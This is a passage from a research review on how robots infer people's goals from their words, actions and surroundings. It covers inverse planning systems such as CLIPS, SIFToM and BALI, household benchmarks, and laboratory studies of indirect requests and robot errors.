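To see whether people do, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through small grids. Reaching the goal earned participants 10 points, and stepping on each of three tile colors was either safe or lost them 2 points, which made eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Simulated robots then guessed the rules from the participants' moves.

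As the theory predicted, a pedagogic robot watching people who weren't trying to teach did worse than a literal robot watching people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when both watched people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to be teaching. Simulating that mix of people reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and hardly affected the literal robot. But this explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%.

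Giving the robot a more accurate mixed model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring goals. This can happen if it gets better at predicting actions that already reveal the goal but gets the ambiguous ones wrong.

Their case for literal robots is based on one set of movements in small grids. It doesn't transfer directly to speech, because pragmatic listeners did much better with instructions in the mushroom experiment.

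A literal robot can also be too hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. The human wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, and the human, who wants A, puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that a human who wanted B would do this half the time, so it raises the probability of A only to 1/3. It then puts the last block on top, completing B. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side, so the human gets B with either move.

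A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that rules out A. It therefore takes a block at the side as a signal for A, however unlikely A seemed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this inference works when every goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside for the human.

They argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even when the robot's model of the human is wrong. But in the example, a person who wants B and casually starts with the side block will get the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot, whereas the literal robot would have guessed correctly. The pragmatic assumption helps people who are trying to overcome a robot's strong prior but harms people who aren't trying to signal anything. The example is a two-goal calculation with no human participants, so it can't show which kind of person is more common.

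### How much a wrong model of people can cost

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a tiny error in the robot's model of people can produce a very large error in the preferences it infers. The proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behavior is changed at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. Under a smoothness assumption that rules this out, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the average error in the model, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on how wrong those preferences can be.

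The kind of error a robot makes about a person matters too. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were approximately rational did more damage than the irrationality itself. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. For example, if an owner leaves mugs on the counter because the dishwasher is full, the robot could learn that mugs belong there.

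### Leaving things as found

A robot can learn something about preferences before anyone gives it an order. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been moving around the room for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go around it.

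Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. The robot sees only the current state of the room, *s*₀, and assumes that Alice has been acting for *T* steps. The probability of finding the room in this state, if Alice's preferences are θ, is the sum over every possible history, τ, that ends in it:

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

The algorithm starts with a guess at the preferences, θ, and predicts how someone with those preferences would behave, allowing for some mistakes. It weights each history that could have led to the room's current state by its probability given that state. It then adjusts θ to make the more heavily weighted histories more likely, and repeats these steps until θ settles. Finally, it adds the inferred preferences to the stated task, with a parameter that controls how much the task counts.

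The length of time matters because it determines how many chances Alice had to break the vase. If a careless person would break it on one crossing in ten, it would survive two crossings with a probability of 0.81, so the robot can infer very little from finding it intact. It would survive thirty crossings with a probability of only about 0.04.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three simpler robots in small simulated grids. One followed only the stated task. Another also had a penalty for any change to the room's features, and the third had a penalty for making future states harder to reach. These are the results when the algorithm knew where Alice had started:

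| Test | Task only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train to avoid | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, as the task states | Succeeds | Only if penalty is small | Only if penalty is small | Succeeds |
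| Train needs a battery, but the task omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery tests, a battery was gone and the train was still running. The new algorithm correctly inferred from this that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries.

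The algorithm broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the intact vase was no evidence of what she wanted. The algorithm avoided the vase when it was uncertain where she had started, because some of her possible routes then went past it.

The algorithm also depends on assuming correctly how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too few steps, and if it assumes too many, it still tends to learn what not to do but can miss tasks Alice wants done. Two apples in a basket suggest some interest in apples if Alice has had a few steps, but almost none if she has had a hundred. Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm complete knowledge of how the room worked and a list of features that might matter, which a robot in a real home wouldn't have.

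In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of features with learned ones and extended the method to simulated bodies. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like figure balancing on one leg, the method learned to balance fairly well. However, models that run backwards in time were hard to train, and on some tasks a much simpler method that tried to stay close to the observed state did better. Lindner and colleagues also note that several people usually shape an environment, and that a room may be messy only because its owner has been too busy to clean it.

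The messy room is the central problem for a robot told to clean. The command shows that the owner doesn't want the table left exactly as it is, so finding mugs on it is poor evidence that they belong there. Shah and colleagues recognize this conflict and suggest that the robot could separate general conditions, such as not breaking things, from the task Alice was pursuing, or ask her when the two disagree.

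Leaving things as found is still a sensible default for objects the command doesn't clearly cover. The desk-clearing robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) must leave uncertain items untouched, and a tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) requires robots not to disturb objects already in their places. Robots can also learn from a household's habits which objects to leave alone.

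A small clue can change the robot's best choice when one mistake is much worse than the others. Suppose the robot gives the loose sheet a 0.002 chance of being wanted and then notices a paperweight on it. If paperweights are just over two and a half times as common on wanted sheets as on rubbish, the probability rises above 0.005 and setting the sheet aside becomes the better choice.

### Where the numbers come from

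The robot can't work out the 0.002, or how often people put paperweights on rubbish, from theory. Both are facts about particular homes, so the robot needs records of what people keep and where they put it.

The penalties for each outcome are just as uncertain. If the penalty for losing the sheet were 10 instead of 100, the robot should discard it at any probability below 0.05, ten times the earlier threshold. Losing a shopping list may warrant a penalty below 10 and losing a signed contract one far above 100, and the robot may not be able to tell which it is holding. Owners may also differ in how much a full tray annoys them and how many questions they will tolerate.

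A proof also can't establish how people give orders. The models here assume that people choose better actions more often, or that they teach in a particular way, but in the grid experiment many people didn't fit the teaching model even when they had a financial reason to teach.

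## Inferring the goal from words and actions in simulated households

A robot that was in the room before the owner spoke has also seen what the owner was doing. In simulated homes, researchers can measure how much this helps the robot infer the owner's goal, because the program that controls the simulated owner also records the goal.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS) in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS combines evidence from a person's words and actions in one calculation. Inverse planning means reasoning backwards from what somebody does to the goal that would explain it.

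### A person who plans for two

CLIPS treats the situation as an assistance game, but solving one exactly is usually impractical, so the robot relies on a fixed model of the person. In this model, the person chooses a goal and makes a joint plan, which covers their own actions and those they expect from the robot. They then carry out their part, usually choosing efficient actions. At any point they may tell the robot part of the plan.

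Talking takes effort, so the person mentions only a little of the plan. The model randomly selects a few of the next steps, choosing only from the kinds of action people tend to mention, such as picking something up. These make up a formal command, such as "robot hands person a key, key is blue." Given 12 or 18 examples of commands paired with sentences, a language model estimates how likely a person would be to express this command in the words the robot heard. The language model doesn't choose the robot's actions.

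Bayes' rule then combines the evidence:

P(*g*, π | *a*, *u*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(π | *g*) × P(*a* | π) × P(*u* | π)

Here *g* is the goal, π is the joint plan, *a* is what the person has done so far and *u* is what they said. A goal becomes more probable if a plan for it would have led the person to act and speak as they did. One plan can lead to several commands, so the last factor sums the probability of the words over those commands.

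The formula deliberately leaves out the likelihood of the robot's own actions, because the robot chooses them and they aren't evidence of the owner's plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these actions as interventions from outside the model. The robot takes account of how they change the room, but updates its beliefs about the goal only from what the person does and says. Suppose the likelihood were included, and the owner's joint plan for a full table setting would have had the robot fetching forks from the start. A robot that had stood still because it didn't yet know the goal could then count its stillness as evidence that the owner didn't want forks. The longer it waited, the surer it would become that nobody needed its help.

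The robot then picks the action that minimizes the expected effort of finishing the task across the possible goals.

### Forks and knives for how many?

In one test problem, a person puts three plates on the dinner table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to work out how many to bring. There are twelve possible goals, because the person may want one to four places set, each with a plate alone, a plate and cutlery, or a plate, cutlery and a bowl. All twelve start with the same probability.

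Some made-up likelihoods show how the inference works. Suppose that nobody who wanted one or two places would put out three plates. Somebody who wanted three would certainly stop there, and somebody who wanted four would turn to the cutlery before fetching the last plate 20% of the time. The words rule out plates alone. A person who wanted cutlery but no bowls would make this request with probability 0.3, and a person who also wanted bowls would do so with probability 0.1, because they might well have mentioned the bowls. Multiplying these numbers and dividing by the total gives:

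| Goal | Three places | Four places |
|---|---|---|
| Plates and cutlery | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Plates, cutlery and bowls | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The probability of three places is therefore about 0.83. The robot needed the person's words to infer that they wanted cutlery, and the plates to infer how many places to set.

The robot can also start before it is certain. All four remaining goals need at least three forks and three knives, so it should bring those first. By the time it has to decide about a fourth set, the person may have fetched another plate or sat down. But the inference depends on people putting out all the plates before they think about cutlery. If the fourth plate is in the dishwasher, the robot will probably underestimate the number of guests.

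### How well CLIPS performed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The simulated person was preparing food, setting a table or serving drinks, and had 6 or 12 possible goals. Another 30 problems came from a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, where the person wanted one of four gems and the robot could help by fetching keys or unlocking doors.

One baseline made the same calculation from words alone, and another made it from actions alone. A literal follower used a language model to turn the sentence into a command without considering what the person had been doing. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal, and how long the task took compared with CLIPS.

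| Method | True goal, puzzle | Time, puzzle | True goal, household | Time, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal follower | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |

A perfect score on the true goal was impossible because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify it. The times come from a simulated person who planned much as CLIPS assumes people do, so they may make CLIPS look better than it is.

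The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the puzzles, with 50 ratings for each. CLIPS's beliefs about the goal correlated with the average human rating at 0.93, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. The median participant's judgments correlated with the average slightly less, at 0.85 and 0.87. Beliefs based on actions alone correlated at only 0.15. But nobody rated the household problems, so the evidence that CLIPS interprets requests as people do comes from the key puzzles.

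The comparison with GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V gave the true goal a probability of 0.29 in the puzzle, and its answers correlated with human ratings at about 0.1. The answers were right about what keys were for, but they included made-up labels for objects and errors about which doors blocked which gems. The test therefore measures how well the model read the picture more than whether it could infer a goal.

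CLIPS sometimes did more than the person asked. When someone requested one red key but needed two to reach the gem, it fetched both. It also took into account its uncertainty about which gem the person wanted. When asked to unlock a red door where there were two, it chose the one that kept both likely gems within reach. A version that pursued a single goal, chosen at random in proportion to its probability, opened the riskier door 66% of the time.

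In one puzzle, CLIPS read too much into the person's inefficient route, inferred the wrong goal, and confidently gave the wrong help. In the main tests, the robot stopped updating its beliefs once it had heard the instruction. When it continued to learn from the person's later actions, it chose the right help in every puzzle. A household robot should therefore keep watching the person after it starts work.

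### Hundreds of thousands of possible goals

CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which is feasible for 12 goals but not for all the goals possible in a household. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) introduced a benchmark with more than 300,000 possible goals, generated from 69 templates based on real household tasks. Its 10,000 episodes are all in text, and a typical scene contains over 200 movable objects.

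In each episode, a simulated person follows an optimal plan, stops partway through and asks the robot for something. For example, the person has put fruit on the table to slice it and says "Bring me that," meaning the knife in the sink. A rational speech act model chooses the words, balancing clarity against length. The episodes have four levels of difficulty:

- At Level 1, the words are enough to identify a suitable object.
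- At Level 2, the robot also has to infer the person's goal.
- At Level 3, it must also consider what else the person could have said. Suppose a coat and a book would both be useful, the only coat is on the sofa and there are books all over the room. Somebody who wanted the coat wouldn't need to mention the sofa, so "Could you pass that from the sofa?" probably means a book.
- At Level 4, the request remains ambiguous even after all this reasoning.

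People who could see the full description of the scene succeeded in 92%, 80%, 36% and 16% of episodes at the four levels. They played only 25 episodes per level, but the drop is too large to be chance. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum explain that some Level 3 episodes are unsolvable because the simulated person chooses words for a listener who already knows the goal. The speaker model takes this shortcut because calculating what a listener could infer about so many goals would take too long. Real owners may also overestimate what a robot knows, but nobody has shown that they do so in the same way.

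A later system first works out what the person wants the robot to do and then plans the movements. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, call this approach FISER. They trained small models, with about five million parameters, on a revised version of HandMeThat. One variant adds a plan-recognition stage, which guesses the part of the person's plan that needs help, such as "all the books go in the box," before identifying the robot's task. These are the success rates, in percent:

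| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Small model, straight to actions | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Small model, task first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| Small model, plan, then task | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, task first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |

Identifying the task first helped at every level. Adding plan recognition helped only at Level 4. At Level 1, it lowered the success rate by 17 points and the rate of picking out the right object from 93% to 82%. An unambiguous request can be understood without inferring the person's plan, and this model replaced its record of the person's actions with its guess about the plan, so a wrong guess could cause errors in later stages.

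The small models that first identified the task outperformed people at Levels 3 and 4. Level 4 requests are ambiguous by design, so a model can do well on them only by knowing what the simulated person tends to want. The models learned this by training on episodes from the same program that generated the test episodes, which would be equivalent to knowing the household in a real home. Their higher scores therefore probably don't mean that they understand people better than other people do.

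Misjudging what the person wanted caused 31% of GPT-4 Turbo's failures at Level 2, and invalid or imaginary actions caused 36%. In another 23%, the model handed over something that was already where the person wanted it.

Newer general-purpose models haven't solved the benchmark. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with a FISER-style prompt on 400 episodes. It succeeded in 81.3% of episodes at Level 1, but only 18.0%, 8.0% and 7.3% at the higher levels. The two studies used different episodes and example solutions, so these results don't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4 Turbo. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues also gave the models a written scene description and a generated picture for each of the person's actions. This made no significant difference in any of 16 comparisons, as one might expect, since another model had produced all the extra material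 from the same text.

### When the person walks away

In HandMeThat, the person stands still after asking. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) tested robots on requests whose meaning becomes clearer as the person moves. For example, someone in a house with two bathrooms says, "Bring me a cup. I will be in the bathroom," and starts walking. The robot should watch long enough to see which bathroom they mean.

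The benchmark has 240 validation tasks and 240 test tasks in ten simulated houses. The robot first explores the house. In a third of the tasks, the object and its destination then stay where they are. In another third, the person has moved the object and gives a hint about where it is. In the rest, the robot must deliver the object to a person who is walking. The instructions come from templates, and the person follows a scripted path.

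The stronger of two systems used GPT-4o as its planner. It was scored out of 100 on both success and route length. With perfect information about its surroundings and no trouble grasping objects, it scored 81 on the static tasks in unfamiliar houses, 52 when the object had moved and 38 when the person was walking. With learned vision and a simple grasping method, the scores fell to 20, 16 and 13. Given the same vision and grasping, even a perfect planner, which would understand every request, succeeded in only 49%, 49% and 63% of the validation tasks.

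The planner made opposite mistakes on clear and ambiguous requests. When the walking person could have been going to several places, it often stopped following too soon, though it still succeeded 75% of the time with perfect perception. When there was only one plausible destination, it usually followed the person anyway to get more evidence, and it succeeded on just 15% of these clear tasks.

That figure partly reflects a strict rule. On clear tasks, the robot counted as failing if it followed the person for more than 50 time steps, in which the person walks about four meters. Owners might find being followed that far mildly annoying, but few would call the task a failure if the robot still brought the cup.

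### Repairing misheard words

All of these systems receive the person's exact words, but a real robot has to recognize speech over household noise, such as a running tap. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the person's inferred goal to correct the robot's speech recognition. If the robot can't tell whether someone said "tomato" or "potato", inferring that they are making a salad makes "tomato" more likely.

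SIFToM first transcribes the speech and uses a language model to identify the task it describes. If the task is valid and the model's confidence is high enough, SIFToM accepts it. Otherwise, SIFToM infers the person's likely goals from their actions and works out which tasks they might delegate to the robot. It then multiplies each task's probability given the actions by its probability given the transcript, and chooses the task with the highest result.

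To test SIFToM, the researchers collected 280 spoken instructions for 66 VirtualHome scenarios and made altered copies with background noise, foreign accents or mispronounced words, for a total of 3,080 recordings. SIFToM identified the right task in 74% of trials. People did so in 80%, a standard pipeline that used the speech recognizer Whisper in 64%, and inference from actions alone in 44%.

Better transcription didn't reliably lead to better help. Google's Gemini got 27% of words wrong when it worked from speech alone, compared with Whisper's 39%, but it identified the task no more often. Many wrong words don't matter, but confusing "tomato" with "potato" can put the wrong ingredient in a salad.

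SIFToM's mistakes also did less harm. About 70% of its wrong guesses still advanced the shared goal, for example when it brought the right items in the wrong number, compared with less than 40% for the other systems. It slowed the person down in 10.2% of trials, while the others did so in more than 18%.

The researchers then recorded 36 videos of a person preparing breakfast in a real room and added household noise. SIFToM inferred the right task in 83% of the videos, compared with 65% for the next best system and 100% for people. In a demonstration with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the speech recognizer transcribed a request as "Can you pass the CD box?" The person had put out a bowl and milk, and there was no CD in sight, so the robot fetched the cereal.

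The confidence check keeps the robot from overriding an unusual request when it has high confidence in what it heard. But the language model receives only the transcript. If the recognizer writes "potato" when the person said "tomato," the transcript still describes a valid task, and the robot may never consider that the person's goal is to make a salad.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

SIFToM and CLIPS both need a complete list of possible goals. A language model can avoid this requirement by inferring the goal directly. Tomcat, the system in *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), does this from a few examples of step-by-step reasoning. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues report that it matched human participants on a task designed for the study.

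*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) keeps the planning but has a language model propose the goals. Its system, BALI, uses a stated preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and the person's actions while cooking to keep revising a list of dishes they might be making. It scores possible actions by how well they fit those dishes and the preference, and plans a few steps ahead before choosing one.

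In 967 simulated cooking sessions, a robot using BALI was not given the list of 30 recipes the person might be making. It took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 11.4 to 13.4 for the alternatives. Its best guess at the dish was right about 57% of the time, no better than a method based on dialogue alone. But the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, and it chose actions that suited several likely dishes. When it was given the recipe list, the average fell to 1.9 unnecessary steps.

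BALI can also ask questions. It does so when its uncertainty, measured as a fraction of the maximum possible for the number of goals it is considering, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then declines. With about two questions per session, unnecessary steps fell to 4.1, or 3.1 with a larger language model.

This rule can make the robot ask a question before it needs the answer. In the dinner-table example, the uncertainty across the four remaining goals is 73% of the maximum, so BALI would ask if the interruption cost were below 0.73. But it's already clear that the robot should bring three forks and three knives. A better rule would also depend on whether the answer could change what the robot does next.

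The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they took turns with the robot. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials on a real robot arm, with mock ingredients and members of their research group as participants. They announced each action so that the robot didn't have to recognize it, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. One participant asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there.

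Very little of the language in these simulations came from people making requests in their own words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the instructions for CLIPS, HandMeThat used a formula to choose the wording, and Min and colleagues used templates. Ying and colleagues did collect instructions for their simulated tests from people, but only five of them.

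## Laboratory studies of how people phrase requests to robots and react to being misread

Laboratory studies can supply the language that the simulations lacked, because people choose their own words when they face a robot that seems to be listening. Many of these studies use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls the robot and lets the participant assume it works by itself.

Using a hidden operator lets researchers isolate one kind of failure. When an autonomous robot ignores "Could you bring me a salad?", it may have misheard the words or failed to recognize them as a request, and the participant can't tell which. A hidden operator hears the words correctly and follows a rule, such as acting only on direct commands, so the researchers know why each request failed. They can also test a robot that understands everything, even if no one can build one yet.

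### How often people ask indirectly

Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found that people tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with established social conventions. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) measured how much the setting matters by having 49 people give three orders to a small wheeled robot. About half ordered courses in a pretend restaurant, and the rest told the robot which towers of cans to knock down.

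Indirect requests made up 52% of the 295 relevant utterances, and 69% of participants made at least one. On average, people phrased 75% of their requests indirectly in the restaurant but 16% with the towers. The 2017 paper included a preliminary analysis of the restaurant sessions, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A home probably has some of both settings, since asking for a drink resembles ordering in a restaurant and telling a robot which shelf to empty may be more like the towers.

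Politeness doesn't fully explain the difference. After the session, participants in both settings rated the appropriateness of direct commands at a median of 10 out of 10. "Could I get...?" scored 9.5 in the restaurant and 1 with the towers. The diners apparently didn't think commands were rude, and may just have used the phrases people use in restaurants.

The overall rate is close to a rate reported for ordinary dialogue. Threlkeld and de Ruiter (2022) report that indirect speech acts reach 50% when people are seeking information, although that figure isn't limited to requests.

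People's beliefs about a robot may also affect how they speak to it. Bennett, Williams and colleagues, in *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, had 33 people teach a human and a humanoid robot how to arrange a room. An operator always controlled the robot, but the researchers told 17 of the participants that it was autonomous. In that group, 12 people made at least one indirect request to the human and 5 did so to the robot. Among the 16 who knew that somebody was operating the robot, 8 made an indirect request to the human and 9 to the robot.

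This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The share of instructions that were indirect didn't differ between those given to humans and those given to robots. Bennett and colleagues conclude that people are equally polite to both, but 33 participants are too few to rule out a difference. If the pattern is real, Wizard of Oz studies will overestimate how often people make indirect requests whenever participants suspect an operator. In the restaurant and tower study, participants rated their belief that somebody was controlling the robot remotely from 1 to 10. The most common answer was 1, but the median was 5, so many participants had at least some doubt that the robot was acting on its own.

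### A waiter that takes everything literally

In each of Williams and colleagues' settings, about half the participants had a robot that interpreted indirect requests literally. It answered "Could I get a salad?" with "Yes, that is permissible." If someone said "I'd like a salad," it thanked them for sharing an interesting fact and asked for their order.

One diner asked for water ten times without success, trying "can I have", "I'll take", "can you bring me" and several other openings rather than a plain command. "My order is water" finally worked, and the diner then ordered cakes and noodles the same way.

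Other participants seem to have adapted too. The median participant made only indirect requests to the robot that understood them, but phrased 40% of requests indirectly to the literal robot. Every failed request to the literal robot led to another attempt, which gave people more chances to be indirect, so the way requests were counted probably doesn't explain the lower figure. Williams and colleagues had expected people to prefer indirect requests even when they didn't work, but concluded that their results didn't really support this. They suspect that participants might have made no indirect requests if told at the start that only commands would work.

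The median participant needed six utterances to complete three orders with the literal robot, compared with four with the robot that understood. Part of this difference is unavoidable in such a short task, since every misread request adds at least one utterance.

People also liked the literal robot slightly less. Its median score for ease of interaction was 8 out of 10, compared with 10 for the other robot, and its median score for being annoying was 2, compared with 1. Someone who had to deal with its misreadings every day might rate it lower.

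When the researchers asked what participants would do differently next time, 34 of the 49 said they would change their phrasing, but only 13 made clear how. Seven would be more direct. All seven had interacted with the literal robot, and one planned to speak to it "very literally, not like a human." The other six would be less direct, mostly out of curiosity about what would happen.

### Rules that recover the request

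"Could I get a salad?" is relatively easy to interpret because it is a stock phrase. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) uses a scale that runs from the command "Open the window" through the conventional request "Can you open the window?" to a strong hint, "I wish we had some fresh air," and a mild one, "The air feels stuffy." A designer can list the conventional openings in advance, but not the hints.

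Briggs and colleagues built a system that handled every indirect request in their experiments, as well as other common forms. It used the kind of rules that Briggs and Scheutz describe in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*. Each rule links a phrasing, in a given context, to a literal meaning and an intended one. For example, the literal meaning of "Can you stop?" is a question about ability, and the intended meaning is a request to stop. In a demonstration, someone asked a small humanoid robot this question while it was turning. The robot checked that it was able to stop, said "Yes," and stopped.

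The system keeps the literal meaning of a request as well as the intended one because people tend to find a reply more polite if it addresses both. However, a busy robot asked "Could you grab me a glass of water?" might then reply, "Yes. Sorry, I am busy," which sounds like agreeing and then refusing. Briggs and Scheutz have the robot say "but" between the two parts when they conflict. For "Would you mind getting off my foot?", answering the literal question is pointless at best, so a special rule can treat both meanings as a request to move.

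A robot that stores a question's literal and indirect meanings still doesn't know whether the speaker intended both. If a new owner asks "Can you carry mugs?" out of curiosity, a robot following a rule like the one for "Can you stop?" would answer correctly and then move the mugs. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* addresses this by setting out what the speaker must believe and intend for a sentence to carry an indirect meaning.

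Earlier rule-based systems didn't account for the possibility that a robot may also be unsure of the context or of the words themselves. *A Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Approach to Understanding Indirect Speech Acts* (Williams, Núñez and colleagues, 2014) attached uncertainty to the interpretation, using a theory of evidence that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) showed how a robot could learn the amount of uncertainty to assign to each rule.

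### Working with a robot across a table

Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, studied people who had to work with a robot step by step, rather than give it separate orders as in the waiter and tower-toppling experiments. Each of 36 participants did three tasks with TIAGo, a robot with a head, torso and arm. They built a structure from foam bricks, sorted cubes, and sanded a block that the robot held and turned. Only the participant knew the goal at the start.

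The robot acted on both direct and indirect requests for half the participants, and only on commands for the other half. When someone in the second group said "Let's move on to the third column," the robot replied "It's a good suggestion" and did nothing.

One operator moved the robot from behind a one-way mirror. Another sat beside the robot in full view and chose its replies. The researchers told participants that this second person was there to press the emergency button, and nobody reported noticing the deception.

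After each task, participants rated the robot and the collaboration. People whose robot understood indirect requests gave higher ratings on all four measures. The table converts Zhang and colleagues' estimates into odds ratios, assuming they used the standard version of their statistical model. A value of 3 means that the odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were three times as high for people whose robot understood indirect requests.

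| What participants rated | Odds of a higher rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the teamwork | 2.6 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| Sharing a goal with the robot | 10 | 2.8 to 36 |
| Trust in the robot's performance | 3.0 | 1.1 to 7.9 |
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 15 | 4.0 to 56 |

The effects on shared goals and humanness are large, though the intervals are wide. The effects on fluency and trust are less certain. All four were measured by questionnaire, so they show that people felt the team worked better, but not whether it finished sooner or made fewer mistakes. Trust in the literal robot stayed high, apparently because it completed the tasks. One participant considered it capable and reliable as long as there was something they could say to make it do the job.

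Participants with the literal robot often thought it had misheard them, so they repeated the same indirect request slowly, word by word, which couldn't work. Most eventually switched to commands, though they occasionally lapsed, but one still preferred indirect requests despite knowing that the robot couldn't understand them. Some didn't mind adapting and thought it was their job to make themselves clear. Others found that turning a thought into a command took effort, especially when speaking aloud.

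One participant gave mostly commands even to the robot that understood everything, because using language models had made him doubt that it would follow a hint. Several participants said they would want to give direct commands for high-risk tasks, where a misunderstanding could do more harm.

People tended to drop the stock phrases when they were confident that the robot understood what they were doing. During the sanding task, for example, one person just said "And the last one please" to have the robot turn the block to its final side. If people say less to a real robot that understands them well, a better robot could receive vaguer requests and have more chances to guess wrong.

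Zhang and colleagues describe their experiment as an ideal case in which the robot, controlled by a hidden operator, made no mistakes. The experiment therefore compared perfect understanding of indirect requests with none at all. A robot that understands "Can you...?" but sometimes misreads a hint would fall somewhere in between, and the ratings don't show where.

### When the robot does the wrong thing

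The closest evidence on how people react to over-inference comes from experiments in which researchers program robots to make mistakes. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people build a bench and pack boxes with a robot arm that ran without a hidden operator. The programmed mistakes were missing a pipe, handing over the wrong pipe, putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies, and pausing for seven seconds while holding some earbuds.

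One version of the robot waited for people to report a mistake. The other also watched their faces and listened for remarks that suggested something had gone wrong, then asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" On average, the first version took 11.2 seconds to detect an error in the building task and 6.7 seconds in the packing task, compared with 9.0 and 4.8 seconds for the second. In the building task, people also rated the second version's handling of errors higher, with a median of 6.25 out of 7 compared with 5.

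Some people were reluctant to complain. One hadn't planned to report a mistake because the robot might not be able to fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. A household robot therefore shouldn't treat silence as approval. Watching the owner's face doesn't help if the owner has left the room, as in the dining table example. Even a visible reaction may come too late, since a robot could shred a form within nine seconds.

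The robot disregarded information it had when it got the pipe wrong and misplaced the nuts. Participants had to name the color of the pipe they wanted, and the packing task had one box for food and another for office supplies. A robot that recycles a half-finished crossword, by contrast, has guessed wrong about something the instruction left unstated.

Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, studied purely physical errors. A robot fed ten younger adults and wiped shaving cream off their legs, and it only fed nine older adults in an independent living facility. After three successful attempts at each task, the robot made three deliberate errors over the next six attempts. For example, it stopped wiping early, scooped up no food, or caught the spoon on the bowl and flung food at the person.

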